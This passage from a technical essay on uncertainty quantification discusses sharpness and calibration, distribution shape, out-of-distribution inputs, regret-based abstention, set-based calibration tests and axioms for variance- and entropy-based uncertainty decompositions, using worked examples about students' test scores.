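| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |

The four forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster has the narrowest intervals. Its σ is also the same every day, so a constant σ isn't always a fault. Levi and colleagues suggested the coefficient of variation of σ as a check, but it is 0 for both the best and the worst forecaster here.

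Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that maximizing sharpness subject to calibration leads to the ideal forecast, but they showed that requiring only a straight calibration curve doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two kinds of day are equally common, with true standard deviations of 1 and 0.25. Under their construction, a forecaster can instead state about 0.79 and 0.40, with suitably shaped distributions, and still have the right share of outcomes below every stated percentile. The average stated variance is then 0.39, compared with a true average of 0.53, so choosing the sharpest forecast with a straight curve would favor this incorrect forecast over the correct one.

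*Evaluating Density Forecasts* (Tsyplakov, 2011) shows that the conjecture holds under a stricter condition: among cases with the same stated distribution, the outcomes must follow that distribution. The expected proper score then depends only on sharpness, so the sharpest forecast is also the best. Tsyplakov still finds a separate sharpness criterion somewhat excessive, because proper scores already combine sharpness with calibration and few real forecasts meet the strict condition. By this argument, Rosenblatt and Witter already reward sharpness when they compare methods by NLL.

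Pernot objects that sharpness has no target value. An average width of 4.65 can be judged only by comparison, for example with a calibrated method whose width is 3.29. *Robust and scalable uncertainty estimation with conformal prediction for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2022) adds that the comparison is fair only between calibrated methods at the same confidence level.

In *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, Pernot (2022) proposes replacing sharpness with "tightness", a term that covers both uncertainty-conditional and feature-conditional calibration. This doesn't really conflict with Gneiting and colleagues, who were writing for a user choosing between forecasters. Tightness is more useful for checking a single model against the calibration axiom, because a subset whose stated and actual spreads differ is evidence of an error, whereas a wide interval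 may just mean that the outcome is hard to predict.

### The shape of the distribution

For a yes-or-no outcome, σ determines the whole distribution except for which answer is more likely, but numerical outcomes with the same expected value and σ can have very different distributions. The steady student has an expected score of 75 and σ = 3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the student scores below 63 about once in 32,000 tests. If they follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same σ, it happens about once in 420. Without any assumption about shape, we can conclude from the true σ only that the chance is at most 1 in 17.

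The difference also appears at less extreme scores. A student who scores 60 on half of all tests and 90 on the other half has the same mean (75) and σ (15) as the erratic student, but never scores below 60. A student with the same mean and σ whose scores follow a bell curve scores below 60 about one time in six.

An interval doesn't determine σ either. The steady student's 80% interval under a bell curve runs from 71.2 to 78.8. A t distribution with the same interval has σ = 3.5 with four degrees of freedom and 4.1 with three. With two degrees of freedom, σ is infinite, which is possible for an unbounded outcome but not for test scores. This is the weakness Rosenblatt and Witter see in quantiles.

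The benchmark's regression score, the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution, doesn't reveal an error in the distribution's shape if the predicted mean μ and standard deviation σ are correct. The score depends on the outcomes only through their squared z-scores, which average 1 in that case, so the expected score is the same whether the outcomes are normally distributed or heavy-tailed.

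*The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) refers to a "formidable loss of information" when a developer reduces uncertainty to one number. How much the loss matters depends on the decision. A school may need only σ to find out whose results vary most, but to estimate a student's chance of failing, it needs the distribution, or at least an interval whose coverage has been checked.

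### Cases unlike the training data

Because σ is meant to describe only aleatoric uncertainty, an estimate of it can be exactly right without indicating that an input is beyond what the model has learned to predict.

Suppose a school trains a decision tree on students who slept between six and nine hours before a test, then uses it for a student who slept two. The tree has no training cases below six hours, so at any depth it gives this student the same prediction as someone who slept about six, μ = 75 with σ = 5. If students who sleep two hours actually average 55 with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of σ satisfies both axioms even though the prediction is 20 points too high, or four times the stated σ.

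If the true σ after two hours of sleep were 15, the estimate would violate the calibration axiom. But test data from the same population as the training data would contain no such students, so no calibration test using those data would find the violation.

Disagreement between models can give the missing warning. If five neural networks predict 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 for this student, each with σ = 5, the variance of their predictions is 200. The formula of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gives a combined variance of 225, so σ rises from 5 to 15. This warning is unreliable, though, because similarly designed networks may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

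### Why σ alone is a poor guide to abstaining

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, define the missing part as regret, the model's expected error minus that of the best possible predictor. For squared error, regret is the squared gap between μ and the true expected outcome, as in this comparison of three students:

| Student | True σ | Error in μ | Variance | Regret | Expected squared error |
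|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Erratic | 15 | 0 | 225 | 0 | 225 |
| Slept two hours | 5 | 20 | 25 | 400 | 425 |

A system that abstains on high σ turns away the erratic student first and makes an automatic prediction for the one who slept two hours. Paplhám and colleagues prove that this is the wrong order. They consider a developer who wants to decide as many cases as possible while keeping both the average error and the average regret within limits. The best rule abstains on the cases with the highest values of

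(1 − λ)A + λE,

where A is the aleatoric part (here the variance), E is the regret, and λ lies between ½ and 1. Regret therefore always gets at least as much weight as variance. Ranking by σ alone would require λ = 0, which is outside the range.

The benchmark uses σ in this way when it tests abstention. The loss is small if the training data cover everyone well, because regret is then close to zero. The loss could be large if the applicants differ from the people in the training data. But a developer can't observe regret directly, and a poor estimate could make the ranking worse.

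### Testing estimates of epistemic uncertainty

Measuring regret requires the true distribution of the outcome. Paplhám and colleagues approximated it with images that many people had labeled, treating the labels for each image as a sample from the true distribution. They ranked 14 methods by how well each method's epistemic estimates identified regret, and compared this ranking with the results of more common tests. Some methods near the top on one test were near the bottom on another, although each test's ranking was stable across random seeds.

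One common test measures how well an estimate separates inputs like the training data from inputs that come from elsewhere. The best possible score for this task is how common an input is in one source relative to the other, which doesn't depend on whether the model's prediction is wrong. That score would flag the student who slept two hours even if the prediction of 75 were correct. Another test, active learning, scores an estimate higher for picking the cases whose labels would most improve a newly trained model. Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers must say which decision an epistemic estimate should support.

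#### A calibration test for sets of distributions

Some methods represent epistemic uncertainty as a set of candidate distributions for each case. In *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) call such a set valid if it contains the true distribution for every case. They form the set from all weighted averages of an ensemble's predictions. They then test the weaker condition that some choice of weights produces a calibrated classifier. The weights may vary from case to case, since different ensemble members may be better in different regions.

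Jürgens and colleagues choose the weights by training a neural network on separate data, with a loss that combines a proper score with a measure of calibration error. They then combine the ensemble's predictions on the test data and check the result with a simulation test like the one described earlier for a single classifier. They reject the set if the combined predictions fail.

In simulations with 400 test cases, the test wrongly rejected calibrated sets about as often as the significance level allowed, while an earlier version usually rejected them less often than that. The test's error rate sometimes exceeded the level because the network doesn't always find the best weights. With most measures of calibration error, the test reliably detected sets that excluded the true distribution. On ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the results depended heavily on the measure. The test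 rejected more often on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, and networks that used dropout were less calibrated than ordinary ensembles.

Passing the test doesn't show that a set is valid, although a rejection is evidence that it is invalid. Suppose half of all borrowers have a repayment probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, and an ensemble's predictions for everyone range from 0.4 to 0.6. The set never contains the true probability, but it passes because it includes a forecast of 0.5 for everyone, which is calibrated. A set that runs from 0 to 1 for every borrower also passes, because it always contains the true probability, but it gives a lender no information, so sets also need something like sharpness.

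The test also requires outcomes, so it can check a set only on the kinds of cases in the test data. It would not have shown whether an ensemble's set was wide enough for the student who slept two hours.

### Axioms for formulas

An ensemble's predictions have to be turned into numbers for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty by a formula. The axioms mentioned at the start apply to these formulas. *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2025, preprint of a 2026 conference paper) proposes six such axioms for numerical outcomes and applies them to two common formulas.

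The variance formula, from Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, uses the average of the members' predicted variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of their predicted means as the epistemic part. The entropy formula measures spread on a logarithmic scale. For members that predict normal distributions, its aleatoric part is the average of ½ ln(2πeσ²), and its epistemic part is the average divergence of the members' distributions from a distribution with averaged parameters.

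| Axiom, in outline | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A0: uncertainty is never negative | Yes | Epistemic part only |
| A1: epistemic uncertainty is zero only if a single candidate is left | No | Yes |
| A2: epistemic uncertainty is lowest for a single candidate and highest for infinitely spread ones | Yes for normal and some other distributions | Lower limit only |
| A3: a wider predicted distribution has more aleatoric uncertainty | Yes | Yes for normal and many other distributions |
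| A4: moving candidates apart around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty | No | Not always for total |
| A5: shifting all candidates equally leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged | Yes for normal and some other distributions | No |

The entropy formula fails A0 because its logarithm makes the entropy negative when σ is small enough. The steady student's σ of 3 points gives an entropy of 2.5. If the school records scores as fractions of 100, the same σ is 0.03 and the entropy is −2.1. Bülte and colleagues object that negative uncertainty has no natural interpretation.

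The variance formula's failure on A1 matters more for σ. Suppose two networks both predict 75 for a student, but one gives σ = 3 and the other σ = 15. The variance formula gives an epistemic part of zero because the predictions agree, even though the networks differ on how predictable the student is. The entropy formula gives about 0.48. The consistency axiom concerns this kind of disagreement, so a developer who uses the variance formula has a reason to compute the consistency score too.

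A5 is more debatable. If two networks predict variances of 1 and 5, the entropy formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.15. Adding 10 to both variances lowers it to 0.006. Bülte and colleagues consider this counterintuitive, since the variances are as far apart as before. But the first pair differs by a factor of five and the second by less than 1.4, so the second pair arguably disagrees less. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* connects the question to the choice of loss, because a shift of a given size counts the same everywhere under squared error but not under logarithmic loss.

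Bülte and colleagues conclude that variance satisfies more of the axioms and is easier to interpret, but that its epistemic part can be zero when real uncertainty remains. They acknowledge that other sets of axioms are possible, and leave open whether any formula can satisfy all of theirs. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes formulas whose aleatoric and epistemic parts satisfy an adapted version of the six axioms, with A4 weakened to require only that uncertainty not fall. Its measure of total uncertainty still violates A4. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression* (Bülte, Sale and colleagues, 2026) offers a family of formulas in which the developer's choice of kernel determines how strongly a measure responds to heavy tails or unfamiliar inputs.

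A formula can satisfy every axiom of this kind and still give a wrong result, because its result depends on the predictions it receives. If five networks all predict μ = 75 and σ = 3 for the erratic student, whose true σ is 15, only comparing the predictions with outcomes could reveal the error.
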